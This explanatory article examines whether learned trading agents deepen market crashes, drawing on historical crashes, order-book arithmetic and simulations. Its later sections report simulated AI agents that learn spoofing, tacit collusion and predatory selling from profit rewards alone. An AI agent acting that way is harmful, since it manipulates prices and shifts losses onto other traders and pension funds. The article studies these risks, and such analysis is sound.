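# Can machine-learning trading agents be designed to avoid contributing to market crashes?

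## What is a learned trading agent, and when does it contribute to a crash?

A learned trading agent is a computer program that buys and sells financial assets using a policy learned through machine learning. A policy is a rule that determines what the program does, such as placing an order, based on what it observes, such as recent prices. Ordinary automated trading, which is decades older, uses rules that programmers write by hand. Both kinds of program operate in markets that occasionally crash. In a flash crash, the price falls steeply and then largely recovers within minutes or hours. The best-known flash crash, in May 2010, briefly erased nearly one trillion dollars (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*).

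For several reasons, it is hard to know whether a developer can build a learned agent that neither starts nor deepens such a fall. A crash results from the orders of many traders, and the developer controls only one of those traders. The firm that runs the agent earns money from the agent's profit but nothing for keeping the market calm. Some agents keep learning from prices that their own orders have moved. Any claim that an agent is safe also depends on assumptions about what other traders will do.

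### The order book and price impact

Most shares trade through an order book, the exchange's list of standing orders. A bid is an order to buy a stated number of shares at a stated price or lower, and an offer is an order to sell at a stated price or higher. The book below is for an invented share.

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Offer price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 300 | $100.10 | 300 |
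| $99.90 | 400 | $100.20 | 500 |
| $99.70 | 500 | $100.40 | 600 |
| $99.40 | 800 | $100.70 | 800 |
| $99.00 | 1,000 | $101.10 | 1,000 |
| $98.00 | 1,500 | $102.00 | 1,500 |

A trader who wants to sell immediately has to accept the existing bids, highest price first. If buyers want 300 shares at $100.00, a sale of 200 shares leaves the best bid unchanged. A sale of 2,000 shares uses up the bids at $100.00, $99.90, $99.70 and $99.40, leaving the next seller with a best bid of $99.00. The first seller receives $199,330, which is $670 less than 2,000 shares would have brought at $100.00.

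That dollar is the order's price impact, equal to 0.05 cents per share traded. The size of the impact depends on liquidity, meaning how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. In the order book, liquidity is the number of shares waiting near the current price. If half the bids at every level disappear, the same 2,000-share sale fills all the remaining bids down to $99.00 and takes 500 of the 750 shares still wanted at $98.00. The price then falls by two dollars instead of one.

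What happens next depends on the other traders. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, divided traders into two styles. Value traders look for gaps between an asset's price and its fundamental value, which is what the price would be if it reflected all relevant information. If the invented share is still worth $100, they have a reason to buy at $99. Flow-analysis traders study supply and demand, and if they expect more selling, they will sell an asset that is already cheap, which drives its price further below its value. Whether the one-dollar fall fades or grows depends largely on which style has more money behind it at that moment.

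### Where the selling rule comes from

A fixed-rule algorithm, which follows a policy written by a programmer, is not a learned trading agent. Its rule might be to sell 100 shares a minute until 2,000 are sold, or to sell a position once its price falls to a set level (a stop-loss). The programmer may have used past data to choose the numbers, but the program is not trained, and its rule changes only when somebody edits it.

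Supervised learning fits a model to past examples with known answers. A developer might pair the state of the order book at each minute of last year with the price change over the following minute, and train the model to minimize its error in forecasting that change. A fixed rule then trades on the forecast, for example by buying whenever the forecast rise exceeds five cents, so only part of the policy is learned. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private-sector body of market participants, describes an algorithm of this kind that spreads a large order over time to trade near the market's average price. Learned models forecast price and volume, while conventional code splits and schedules the order. After deployment, the firm may refit the forecasting model on newer data, but the trading rule stays as the programmer left it. Hall understood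 in 2024 that firms already worked this way, using deep neural networks to find signals and more predictable algorithms to trade on them. He thought this might be less dangerous than letting the network trade.

In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't write the trading rule either. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible. For the task of selling 2,000 shares within an hour, the developer could set the reward equal to the cash from each sale. Training would favour policies that break up the order and wait for new bids, because a single large sale forfeits $670. But the agent can only learn this in a training market that responds to its orders. In a recording of last year's prices, the agent's sales have no effect on the price.

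After deploying such a policy, the firm can freeze it or let it keep updating on new data (continual learning). FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two corporate bond dealers each deploy a reinforcement-learning agent. Each agent keeps adjusting its quotes, its order sizes and the gap between its buying and selling prices in response to its own trading results, with limited human input.

An LLM agent uses a large language model to make trading decisions. The model's developer trains it on large collections of text and then adjusts it with human feedback, and neither step has to involve trading profit. The model receives prices, news and the user's instructions, and its answer becomes an order to buy or sell. Wang and Saxena note that many published designs divide the work among several agents acting as analyst, researcher, manager and trader.

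An LLM agent can change a lot after deployment even when nobody retrains the model. The user can rewrite the instructions, the stored record of earlier trades grows, and the supplier can replace the model with a newer version. Hall distinguished fine-tuning, which alters the network itself, from in-context learning, which alters only its input. He warned that both risk making the agent adjust too aggressively to new information.

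An order for 2,000 shares has the same impact whichever of these programs sends it. FMSB similarly argues that the risk of an AI application comes from the scope and complexity of its task, not from the technique. The technique does, however, affect what a supervisor can know beforehand. A supervisor can read the price at which a stop-loss will sell in its code, but can't do the same for a neural network. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could flip a network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell", with no easy way for a human to tell an error from a real discovery. FMSB accepts that there will be practical limits to explaining complex models, and recommends that firms concentrate on monitoring the models' outputs and on independent controls.

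### Contribution as a comparison

Many traders sell during a crash, and most of them would not have changed its course by staying away. To say that an agent contributed is to compare two markets, one with the agent and the same one without it. Let the drawdown be the fall from the price before the trouble to the lowest point. Then:

contribution to depth = drawdown with the agents − drawdown without the agents

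A second measure uses the probability of a crash instead of drawdown, subtracting the probability without the agents from the probability with them. The invented order book shows three ways this difference can arise. Its price falls are far too small to count as crashes, but the arithmetic is the same.

An agent can start a fall in price when nobody else is selling. For example, it sells 2,000 shares on a false signal, and the best bid drops from $100.00 to $99.00. Without the agent, the bid would have stayed at $100.00, so the whole dollar is the agent's contribution.

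An agent can deepen a fall by selling into it. Suppose a pension fund sells 2,000 shares, which lowers the best bid from $100.00 to $99.00. An agent whose policy sells after price drops then sells 1,000 shares, which exhausts the bids at $99.00 and leaves $98.00 as the best bid. The drawdown is two dollars with the agent and one dollar without it, so the agent's contribution is one dollar. FMSB describes a worse variant, in which a reinforcement-learning agent treats a price movement caused by its own orders as a signal, and so sells faster the more it has already sold.

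**Withdrawing liquidity.** Here the agent is a market maker, a trader that continuously posts both bids and offers and earns the gap between them. Half of the bids in the book are its own. As the pension fund starts to sell, the agent cancels those bids, and the fund's 2,000 shares push the price down to $98.00 instead of $99.00. The agent has made the fall larger without selling anything. If the agents of FMSB's two bond dealers react to the same event in similar ways, both may withdraw liquidity at once and cause a sharp, short-lived fall in price.

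The contribution can also be negative. An agent that places a new bid for 1,000 shares at $99.40 before the pension fund sells would keep the best bid from falling below that price. The drawdown is then 60 cents instead of a dollar, so the contribution is minus 40 cents.

Measuring how much an agent's withdrawal contributed to a crash requires specifying what would have been there in its place, because "the same market without the agent" can mean more than one thing. If nothing replaces the market maker, the book is half empty from the start, the pension fund's sale takes the price to $98.00 anyway, and the agent's contribution is zero. If a human dealer who keeps quoting would have been there instead, the price stops at $99.00 and the contribution is a dollar. The second comparison is often more realistic. Hall points out that capital moves towards the traders with the best results, so where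 algorithms outperform people, the people lose their funding and leave. After some years of this, removing the algorithms would not bring back the earlier market.

A single run also proves little, because chance affects every trading day. Suppose a researcher simulates the same 1,000 days with and without the agents, keeping the news and outside orders identical, and counts any fall of 5% or more as a crash. Without the agents, there are 20 crashes, with an average drawdown of 6%. With them, those 20 days have an average drawdown of 9%, and another 15 days become crashes, with an average of 5.5%. The agents have raised the probability of a crash on a given day from 2% to 3.5% and deepened the crashes that would have happened anyway by an average of three percentage points. Comparing the average drawdown across all crashes would show only half of that deepening, because the 15 additional crashes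 are mild and bring the average with agents down to 7.5%. Those 15 may include both falls that the agents started and smaller falls that they pushed to 5% or more.

Nobody can observe how the same day in a real market would have gone without the agents, so researchers often use agent-based simulation, an artificial market in which many programmed traders interact and produce the price. Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade a position, then placed hundreds of agents with the same behaviour in such a market. A simulated crash about the size of the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2% without these agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents that sell when prices fall, so the agents contributed 8.1 percentage points. In another test, the agents started the fall. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold its whole position in one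 order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. These results come from one artificial market and would change with the number of agents, the size of their holdings and the depth of the order book. They do not measure how much agents contribute to crashes on any exchange today.

### Use in late 2026

Professional firms and retail customers use such agents quite differently. In *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June, Breeden (2026) sets out the Bank of England's position that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but "that could change quickly". Breeden cites the FMSB review of February 2026 as evidence for this, so the two documents count as one source.

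FMSB based its observations on discussions with practitioners at its member firms. It did not conduct a survey or count how many firms or orders depend on learned models. Its members know these systems first-hand, but they also have an interest in concluding that existing controls mostly suffice. They report that firms most often use AI in trading to produce an input, such as a price forecast or liquidity estimate, for a larger system that does not itself run on AI. Some firms also use it to choose the venue for an order or to split a large order into smaller ones. FMSB found no fully autonomous market-facing system, and it understood that no firm was using generative AI, which includes language models, to trade directly. In announcing the review, FMSB described advanced AI in wholesale markets as being at a relatively early stage.

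Learned trading agents may still be present in professional markets. A reinforcement-learning policy that decides the size and timing of orders is a learned trading agent even if humans supervise it. One of FMSB's illustrative cases is a currency dealer that uses reinforcement learning to adjust its prices and execute its trades. In the same case, the language models are too slow to do more than turn news into signals, several steps away from any order.

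Some retail customers let a language model place their orders. On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) opened a trial version of "agentic trading", which lets customers connect their own AI agent to a brokerage account. At first the agents could trade only shares. The Information reported that they trade a set amount of money in a dedicated account, without a human approving each transaction, and that customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July. With its second-quarter results, Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 agentic trading customers, and by then the agents could also trade options and crypto.

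Robinhood announced on 29 September that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts since May, the latest figure on its own site. It introduced an agent inside its app the same day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users of that agent can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (TradingPedia, 2026) gives the company's figure of nearly 30 million tool queries a day. A tool query can be just a data look-up, so that figure gives little indication of how many orders the agents send.

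The 150,000 customers are about half of one per cent of the 28.7 million funded customers Robinhood reported at the end of September, and some may not be using the accounts they opened. Their orders may barely affect the price of a large company's shares. Wang and Saxena are more concerned about shares with low liquidity, where small orders can move the price. If 1,500 of the 150,000 customers each had an agent holding 100 shares of the same small company, and those agents all sold in response to the same headline, they would place orders to sell 150,000 shares at nearly the same time.

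## How have automated traders deepened crashes while working as designed?

The automated traders in past crashes followed hand-written rules or fairly simple statistical models, and each rule made sense for the investor using it. The main evidence on what happens when one very large seller or many sellers at once follow such rules comes from the crashes of 1987 and 2010 and a 2007 episode that most shareholders never noticed.

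### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. Much of the blame went to portfolio insurance, a technique that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. An insured fund sold shares, or futures contracts on a share index, as the market fell and bought them back as it rose.

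In one simple version of the rule, a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $80 million and keeps three times the difference, $60 million, in shares. If share prices fall 10%, the fund loses $6 million and is worth $94 million. Three times the new difference is $42 million, but the fund still holds $54 million of shares, so it sells $12 million. As long as prices move slowly enough for each sale to go through, the fund never drops below its floor. But it can count on finding buyers only while few others follow the same rule.

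The Brady Commission, a presidential task force that reported in January 1988, estimated that portfolio insurance covered at least $60 billion of shares by the time of the October 1987 crash. Portfolio insurers used models that told them to sell as prices fell. Prices dropped about 10% in the three trading days before Monday, October 19. The commission calculated that the models then required at least $12 billion of sales, of which the insurers had made less than $4 billion. Other traders knew the rest was coming and had a reason to sell first. On the Monday, the insurers sold roughly $6 billion of shares and futures. One of them sold shares in 13 batches of just under $100 million each.

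The commission's figures imply about $1.2 billion of insurance selling for each 1% fall. If sales of that size pushed prices down by another 1%, they would trigger an equal round of selling, and the fall would continue. Nobody has a firm estimate of how much the selling moved prices that day, so the figures show only how large the effect would have had to be to keep the fall going.

Roll (1988) makes a strong argument against portfolio insurance as the cause of the October 1987 crash. He compared 23 national stock markets and found that all of them fell that month, including markets with little computerised trading, and that the American fall was one of the smaller ones. Something common to many countries probably started the decline, but this comparison does not establish how much portfolio insurance deepened it in the United States. Kim and Markowitz (1989) studied that question with an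 early agent-based simulation. Some of their simulated investors kept a fixed proportion of their wealth in shares, which meant buying after a fall, while others followed a portfolio-insurance rule. As the proportion of insured investors rose, the simulated market became unstable.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In August 2007, forced selling caused losses even though the main share index hardly moved. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) studies hedge funds that used statistical models to buy shares they expected to do relatively well and sell short those they expected to do badly. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.) Such a fund bets little or nothing on the market as a whole. It expects a small profit on each position and borrows to increase that profit.

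Hedge funds rarely disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. With $8 of positions for every dollar of capital, the strategy lost 4.6% on 7 August, 11.3% on 8 August and 11.4% on 9 August, then gained 23.7% on 10 August. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, ended that week higher.

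The reversal on the fourth day would be unusual if bad news about hundreds of companies had caused the losses. Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund had closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage securities. It sold the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and bought back the ones it had sold short, which raised theirs. Other funds with similar positions therefore lost money on both. A fund with $8 of positions per dollar of capital loses 8% of its capital when every position moves 1% against it. Those funds then cut their own positions to stay within their limits on loss or borrowing, which caused further losses.

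The evidence is indirect. A simulated strategy stands in for the real funds, and Khandani and Lo could not identify the first seller. If they are right, though, a fund could have tested its own model thoroughly and missed the main danger, which lay in how many other funds had arrived at similar positions. (Whether AI models from different developers would converge in the same way is the subject of a later section.)

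### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 flash crash is far better documented, because the exchange knew which account was on each side of every trade. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares, published the official reconstruction, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, that September. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that was then worth about $55,000.

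At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in a market that was already volatile and short of bids, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to trade 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. Keeping sales to a small share of volume does not ensure that they have little effect on the market, because volume can rise without any new buyers arriving. CME Group, which owns the exchange, published the number of contracts traded in each five-minute period, so 9% of the volume can be calculated for each period.

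| Five minutes from | E-mini contracts traded | 9% of that volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | 73,880 | 6,649 |
| 2:35 p.m. | 161,723 | 14,555 |
| 2:40 p.m. | 247,653 | 22,289 |

The program started two minutes into this period and always lagged the volume by a minute, so its actual sales were somewhat lower, about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Although its rule never changed, the program sold faster and faster as the market became more frantic.

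High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can trade many times a second, were among the first buyers. Longer-term investors and arbitrageurs also bought E-minis. The arbitrageurs sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. High-frequency traders hold only small positions, and as prices kept falling they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought. Then they traded mostly with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect. Each trade added to volume, so for every 100 contracts that passed between high-frequency traders, the sell program's target for the next minute rose by nine.

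Meanwhile, buy orders in the order book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts by 2:45:28, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. By then the E-mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of stop orders would carry the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading restarted with an auction at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to recover. The sell program kept running for several more minutes and sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts as the price rose.

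The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many trading firms had built their systems to pause after an unusually large price move so that staff could check whether the data were correct. These pauses worked as intended, and they removed bids from hundreds of shares at once. Some firms came back with much lower bids, and others stayed out. Stop-loss orders from retail customers then reached nearly empty order books. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

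The exchange's five-second halt stopped everyone at once, which gave buyers time to return while nobody could sell. By contrast, when firms paused separately, others kept selling. The timing is consistent with the halt having caused the recovery, but one afternoon isn't enough to prove it.

### The dispute over the cause

According to the regulators, the sell program triggered the fall and high-frequency traders made it worse. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested the second claim in *The Flash Crash*, using the exchange's records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out the accounts that traded all day but kept their positions small, and labelled the 16 busiest High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They sorted the accounts using only the three earlier days, to avoid circular reasoning.

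The High Frequency Traders behaved on 6 May much as they always did. Second by second, the relation between price changes and their buying and selling was the same during the crash as before it. That relation did change for the slower Market Makers. Orders that traded at once against someone else's standing order made up about 50% of the High Frequency Traders' volume in the three days before the crash and 47% on the day itself.

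Kirilenko and colleagues also explain why these firms could not have stopped the fall. On any of the four days, the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500, while the sell program was for 75,000. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought, and most of that excess went to arbitrageurs. A firm that earns a tiny margin on each trade has good reason to keep its position small. But if all such firms do so, their combined capacity to absorb sales is also small, and a large enough sale will exhaust it.

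These results show that the High Frequency Traders did not panic, but not that they contributed nothing to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the same traders on different days, not the same day with and without them, and a policy that does no harm on an ordinary afternoon can deepen a fall without changing. The traders shed 2,000 contracts just before the halt, which coincided with a significant further drop in price, though the researchers draw no causal conclusion from their statistics. Their data contain only completed trades, so they could not observe anyone withdrawing bids. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, they add that the fastest traders bought just before prices rose and sold just before prices fell, unlike traditional market makers.

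The sell program's role is also disputed. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would hardly have pushed the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's own trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. They also argue that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and the stock market may have broken down. If so, the futures market lost its largest group of buyers during the crash. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. The authorities said his orders had contributed to the order imbalance that day, but few researchers treat them as the main cause.

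Over longer periods, high-frequency trading seems to help markets more than it harms them. Coughlan and Orlov (2022), economists at the CFTC, found that futures markets with more of it had narrower gaps between bids and offers, and that trades moved prices less. Market quality got worse when high-frequency traders traded aggressively, for instance to cut their positions, but the benefit outweighed the damage on average. That average covers many days, so it gives little weight to the few minutes when everyone wants to cut positions at once.

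### Two simulated flash crashes

*The deeds of speed*, a Bank of England working paper (Kårvik, Noss and colleagues, 2018), simulates a market with five traders over a day of 27,000 one-second steps. A noise trader buys and sells at random. A fundamental trader buys when the price is below its estimate of the asset's value, and buys more the wider the gap. A momentum trader sells after falls and buys after rises. Two market makers offer to buy and sell smaller amounts when recent price moves have been large.

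The researchers chose several of the traders' settings so that the simulated price resembled the sterling-dollar exchange rate in early October 2016. When all five traders acted at similar speeds, the price stayed fairly stable. The momentum trader still sold as the price fell and the market makers still pulled back, but the fundamental trader acted in time to buy.

Kårvik and colleagues then let the momentum trader and one of the market makers act much more often than the others. In one run, the noise trader placed a large sell order and the price dipped. The fast market maker took the order as a sign that the asset was worth less, so it lowered its prices and withdrew most of its bids. The momentum trader sold because the price had fallen. With few bids left, that sale pushed the price down further, so the market maker pulled back again. The fall stopped only when the slow fundamental trader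 got a turn to trade.

The largest flash episodes occurred only when a fast momentum trader and a fast market maker were both present. A large initial sale did not produce a crash by itself. Certifying trading programs one at a time would miss the risk from this combination, because each of the two would pass a test in a market that did not contain the other. The crashes happened even though the momentum trader had a position limit and placed smaller orders as it approached that limit.

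In a further experiment, the researchers halted trading for five minutes whenever the price moved by more than 1.5 standard deviations within a minute, and flash episodes became rarer. This was partly because they assumed that every trader had the same chance to trade for five minutes after each halt, which removed the speed difference that had caused the episodes. Kårvik and colleagues also warn that their traders follow fixed rules, whereas real ones might change their behaviour once they knew a halt was possible. They fitted the calm version of the market to data but chose the fast traders' extra speed themselves, so the model is better evidence of how a flash crash can happen than of how often one will.

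Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) simulated the 2010 flash crash in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*. Their model, developed at Imperial College London, simulates the E-mini in steps of a tenth of a second. They added a large seller that copies the selling program from 2010, then changed one condition at a time. The crash was smaller when fundamental traders acted more often, which agrees with the Bank of England model. In much smaller and briefer crashes set off by a sudden artificial shock, how often they traded made no clear difference.

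Raising the seller's share of volume did not always deepen the crash, and changing the market makers' inventory limit (the largest position each may hold) could make the crash deeper or shallower. Below the limit, market makers post bids and offers and wait. Once they reach it, they send market orders to cut their positions, so in a falling market they switch from buying to selling. A higher limit lets them absorb more before they switch, but leaves them with more to sell afterwards. A risk manager therefore can't assume that a tighter limit is safer for the market, even if it is safer for the firm.

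Both models may make recovery easier than it is in reality. Their fundamental traders have a definite estimate of the asset's value and never run out of money. Gao and colleagues also make fundamental traders ever more likely to place orders as the price moves away from that value, while the momentum traders' response levels off. Under these assumptions, buying eventually outweighs selling after a crash. Recovery could be harder if the buyers were short of cash.

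### How stop-losses can feed a fall

A stop-loss is one of the simplest rules that protect their owners but harm the rest of the market. Dealers executing clients' stop-losses contributed to the flash crash of sterling on 7 October 2016. A short calculation shows how such selling can trigger more selling.

Let λ be the price impact in dollars per share sold, q the number of shares that each stop-loss sells, and n the number of stop-losses in each dollar of price below the current one. If the price falls by d dollars, it reaches nd stop-losses. They sell qnd shares, which lowers the price by a further λqnd dollars. The loop gain, G, is the further fall per dollar of the original one:

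G = λqn

The further fall triggers more stop-losses, whose selling causes another fall G times as large as the last, and so on. The total fall is d(1 + G + G² + …), which equals d/(1 − G) if G is below one. If G is one or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the selling continues until no stop-losses remain.

Suppose λ is $0.0004 per share and each stop-loss sells 300 shares, which lowers the price by 12 cents. There are 100 stop-losses below the current price, and an outside event lowers the price by one dollar. How much further the price falls depends on how tightly the stop-losses cluster.

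| | 100 stop-losses over $15 | 100 stop-losses over $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-losses per dollar | 6.67 | 10 |
| Loop gain | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Next falls after the first dollar | $0.80, $0.64, $0.51 … | $1.20, $1.44, $1.73 … |
| Total fall | $5 | $13 |
| Stop-losses used | 33 | 100 |

The number of stop-losses, their size and the initial shock are the same in both columns. With the wider spacing, the fall is five times the original one. With the narrower spacing, it keeps growing and ends at $13 only because no stop-losses are left to sell.

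In the milder case, the original one-dollar fall alone would have triggered about seven stop-losses. The other 26 or so sold because stop-losses set at higher prices had sold and pushed the price down further. Each of the 33 worked as designed, getting its owner out near the chosen price while the market was still falling. None of the owners had reason to worry about a price impact of 12 cents. But at a loop gain of 0.8, each sale eventually costs every remaining holder about 60 cents a share, once the stop-losses it triggers have also sold. An owner who went without a stop-loss would bear the whole risk of a deeper fall and receive almost none of the benefit to the market.

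Liquidity affects the loop gain through the price impact, λ. If market makers withdraw and λ rises by a quarter, to $0.0005, the loop gain in the milder case goes from 0.8 to 1.0 and the fall no longer dies out, even though the stop-losses haven't changed. Similarly, the big crashes in the Bank of England model required one fast trader to sell into the fall and another to remove bids.

The calculation leaves out a great deal, most importantly the buyers who step in when the price looks low. If buyers take b shares for every dollar of the fall, the net selling per dollar is qn − b and the loop gain becomes λ(qn − b). In the runaway case, stop-losses sell 3,000 shares per dollar. Buyers who take 1,000 of these reduce the loop gain from 1.2 to 0.8, so a one-dollar shock again leads to a total fall of five dollars. But the buyers must act as quickly as the stop-losses sell, which the slow fundamental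 traders in both simulations failed to do.

Real price impact also varies from moment to moment and partly fades after a sale. Real stop-losses differ in size and often cluster just below round numbers, which raises n at exactly those prices. Some carry a minimum price and won't sell below it. A halt interrupts the whole process. The formula is useful for seeing which quantities matter, and it would be a poor forecast of any particular crash. (Wang and Saxena have tested stop-losses on simulated LLM agents, which the section on limits and halts takes up.)

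### Borrowed money and forced selling

Danielsson and Shin (2003) called the general problem endogenous risk, meaning risk that arises from the reactions of people inside a system. Their example was the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed when it opened in 2000. When the bridge moved slightly sideways, each pedestrian adjusted to keep their balance. Because everyone was adjusting to the same movement, they fell into step and pushed the bridge further. A risk model that treats prices as something traders observe but don't affect leaves out this kind of risk.

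A limit on borrowing can force sales much as a stop-loss does. Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans, all invested in shares, and its bank caps its holdings at five times its capital. A 1% fall in share prices costs the fund $1 million, leaving it with $19 million of capital and $99 million of shares. Its cap is now $95 million, so it must sell $4 million of shares. A fund at its cap must sell L − 1 dollars of shares for each dollar it loses, where L is the permitted ratio of holdings to capital. If selling $5 million lowers the price of these shares by 1%, the $4 million sale lowers it by 0.8%, so the loop gain is again 0.8.

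Banks can make this worse by lowering the cap during the fall. They do this by raising the margin, the part of a position that a trader must pay for with its own money, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009) analyse in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. Lenders who can't tell whether a price dropped because of bad news or only forced selling tend to ask for more margin when prices become volatile. If the bank in the example raises its margin from 20% to 25%, the cap falls to four times capital. The fund may now hold only $76 million and must sell $23 million instead of $4 million. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show how losses and rising margins can reinforce each other, as forced sales make the market less liquid and lenders become more cautious in response.

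On cryptocurrency exchanges, software carries out this kind of forced sale, closing a customer's position when their collateral runs too low. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. The scale of this forced trading is easier to establish than how much further it pushed prices down.

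Borrowing can turn buyers who normally stabilise prices into sellers. In *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2012), Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos simulate funds that buy an asset only when it is priced below its value. These funds keep the price steady unless they borrow. When they do, they buy more as the price drops until they reach their borrowing cap, and any further drop then forces them to sell, even though the asset is now cheaper. Thurner and colleagues also tested a more sophisticated cap that tightens when prices become volatile. It made the largest falls worse, because funds borrowed more in calm periods and then had to cut back faster when volatility rose.

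## Can the training objective rule out behaviour that deepens crashes?

People wrote the selling rules that deepened the crashes of 1987 and 2010. In reinforcement learning, the developer writes only the reward, and a trading firm's obvious choice is the agent's own profit:

reward = change in the value of the agent's cash and holdings − trading costs

### What a profit reward leaves out

Other traders' losses don't enter this formula. In the order book from the first section, where the best bid is $100.00, suppose a pension fund has to sell 2,000 shares today. If no one else sells first, the fund receives $199,330 and the best bid drops to $99.00. An agent that detects this could borrow 1,000 shares and sell them before the fund does, for $99,870. The fund then has to sell to the remaining bids for $198,460, and the best bid drops to $98.00. If other owners now offer shares at $98.50, the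 agent buys 1,000, returns them to the lender and keeps $1,370.

All of that money comes from other traders. The fund receives $870 less than it would have without the agent. The traders who bid $99.00 lose the other $500, because they now own 1,000 shares that anyone can buy for $98.50. The agent has also added a dollar to the drawdown. Its reward is $1,370, so training will make it more likely to do the same.

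Brunnermeier and Pedersen analysed this strategy in *Predatory Trading* (2005). When some traders know that another must sell, they sell too and buy back later, so the price falls further than the original sale alone would have caused. The market is least liquid when the distressed trader most needs buyers. They also show that a trader can profit from triggering someone else's crisis, and that the crisis can spread to other traders and markets.

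Hall asked in 2024 whether a neural network could find such a strategy without anyone suggesting it. He imagined one program for each of his two trading styles. The value trader, "Val", does badly when supply and demand shift suddenly, but the flow-analysis trader, "Flo", profits from these shifts. Training Flo would therefore favour anything that makes them larger or more frequent. At the extreme, Flo learns that an unstable market offers the largest profits, and it amplifies any outside shock. Nobody would see this behaviour on a normal day, because it appears only when a shock arrives.

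Flo is a thought experiment, and Hall stressed that he was describing possible future agents. The argument applies only to an agent that trades enough to move prices and trains in a market that reacts to its orders. An agent trained on recorded prices can still learn a cruder version of the behaviour. If recorded falls tended to continue for several minutes, selling early would have been profitable, and an agent that learned to do so will add to the next fall.

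### What profit-trained agents have learned in simulations

The evidence that learners discover market manipulation is better. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used reinforcement learning in *Learning Unfair Trading* to model what encourages traders to manipulate prices. Davey (2017) reported in *The Financial World of AI* that the computer scientist Michael Wellman had warned that trading programs might learn to manipulate prices by themselves.

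Byrd (2022) tested this in *Learning Not to Spoof*. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. The simulated market contained 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Byrd added a simple reinforcement learner, rewarded it only for profit after a small fee on each request to the exchange, and did not steer it towards spoofing.

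The learner still spoofed. Its orders averaged 0.755 on a detector that scores recent orders from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing), close to the 0.842 for a spoofing policy that Byrd had written by hand. With orders of 2,500 shares, the largest size tested, it earned an average of $61,764 a day. Nine of the fast traders lost an average of $756,587 each and the tenth lost $214,718, for a total of about $7.0 million. The learner received less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to slower traders who had done nothing unusual. An agent's profit is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. With orders of 1,500 shares, the learner earned almost twice as much, but the fast traders lost less, about $5.0 million.

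Byrd had checked beforehand that spoofing would be profitable in this market and that the learner's actions allowed it. The experiment shows that a profit-seeking agent can learn to manipulate the market when its actions allow it, but not how often that would happen on a real exchange. It also measured gains and losses, not how far prices fell.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a less obvious harm in a simulated market. In each period, a few speculators know what an asset is worth. They trade alongside traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore the latest news, and a market maker who sets the price. Heavy buying by one speculator raises the price for the others, so the group earns most when each holds back. Each speculator is a separate learning program that is rewarded for its own profit and cannot communicate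 with the others.

With two speculators and little random trading, the programs learned to trade cautiously as long as the previous price looked normal. After a large price deviation, both traded aggressively for about two periods, which made it unprofitable for either to abandon the cautious strategy. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way to what a perfect cartel would earn. When the programs could not see the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

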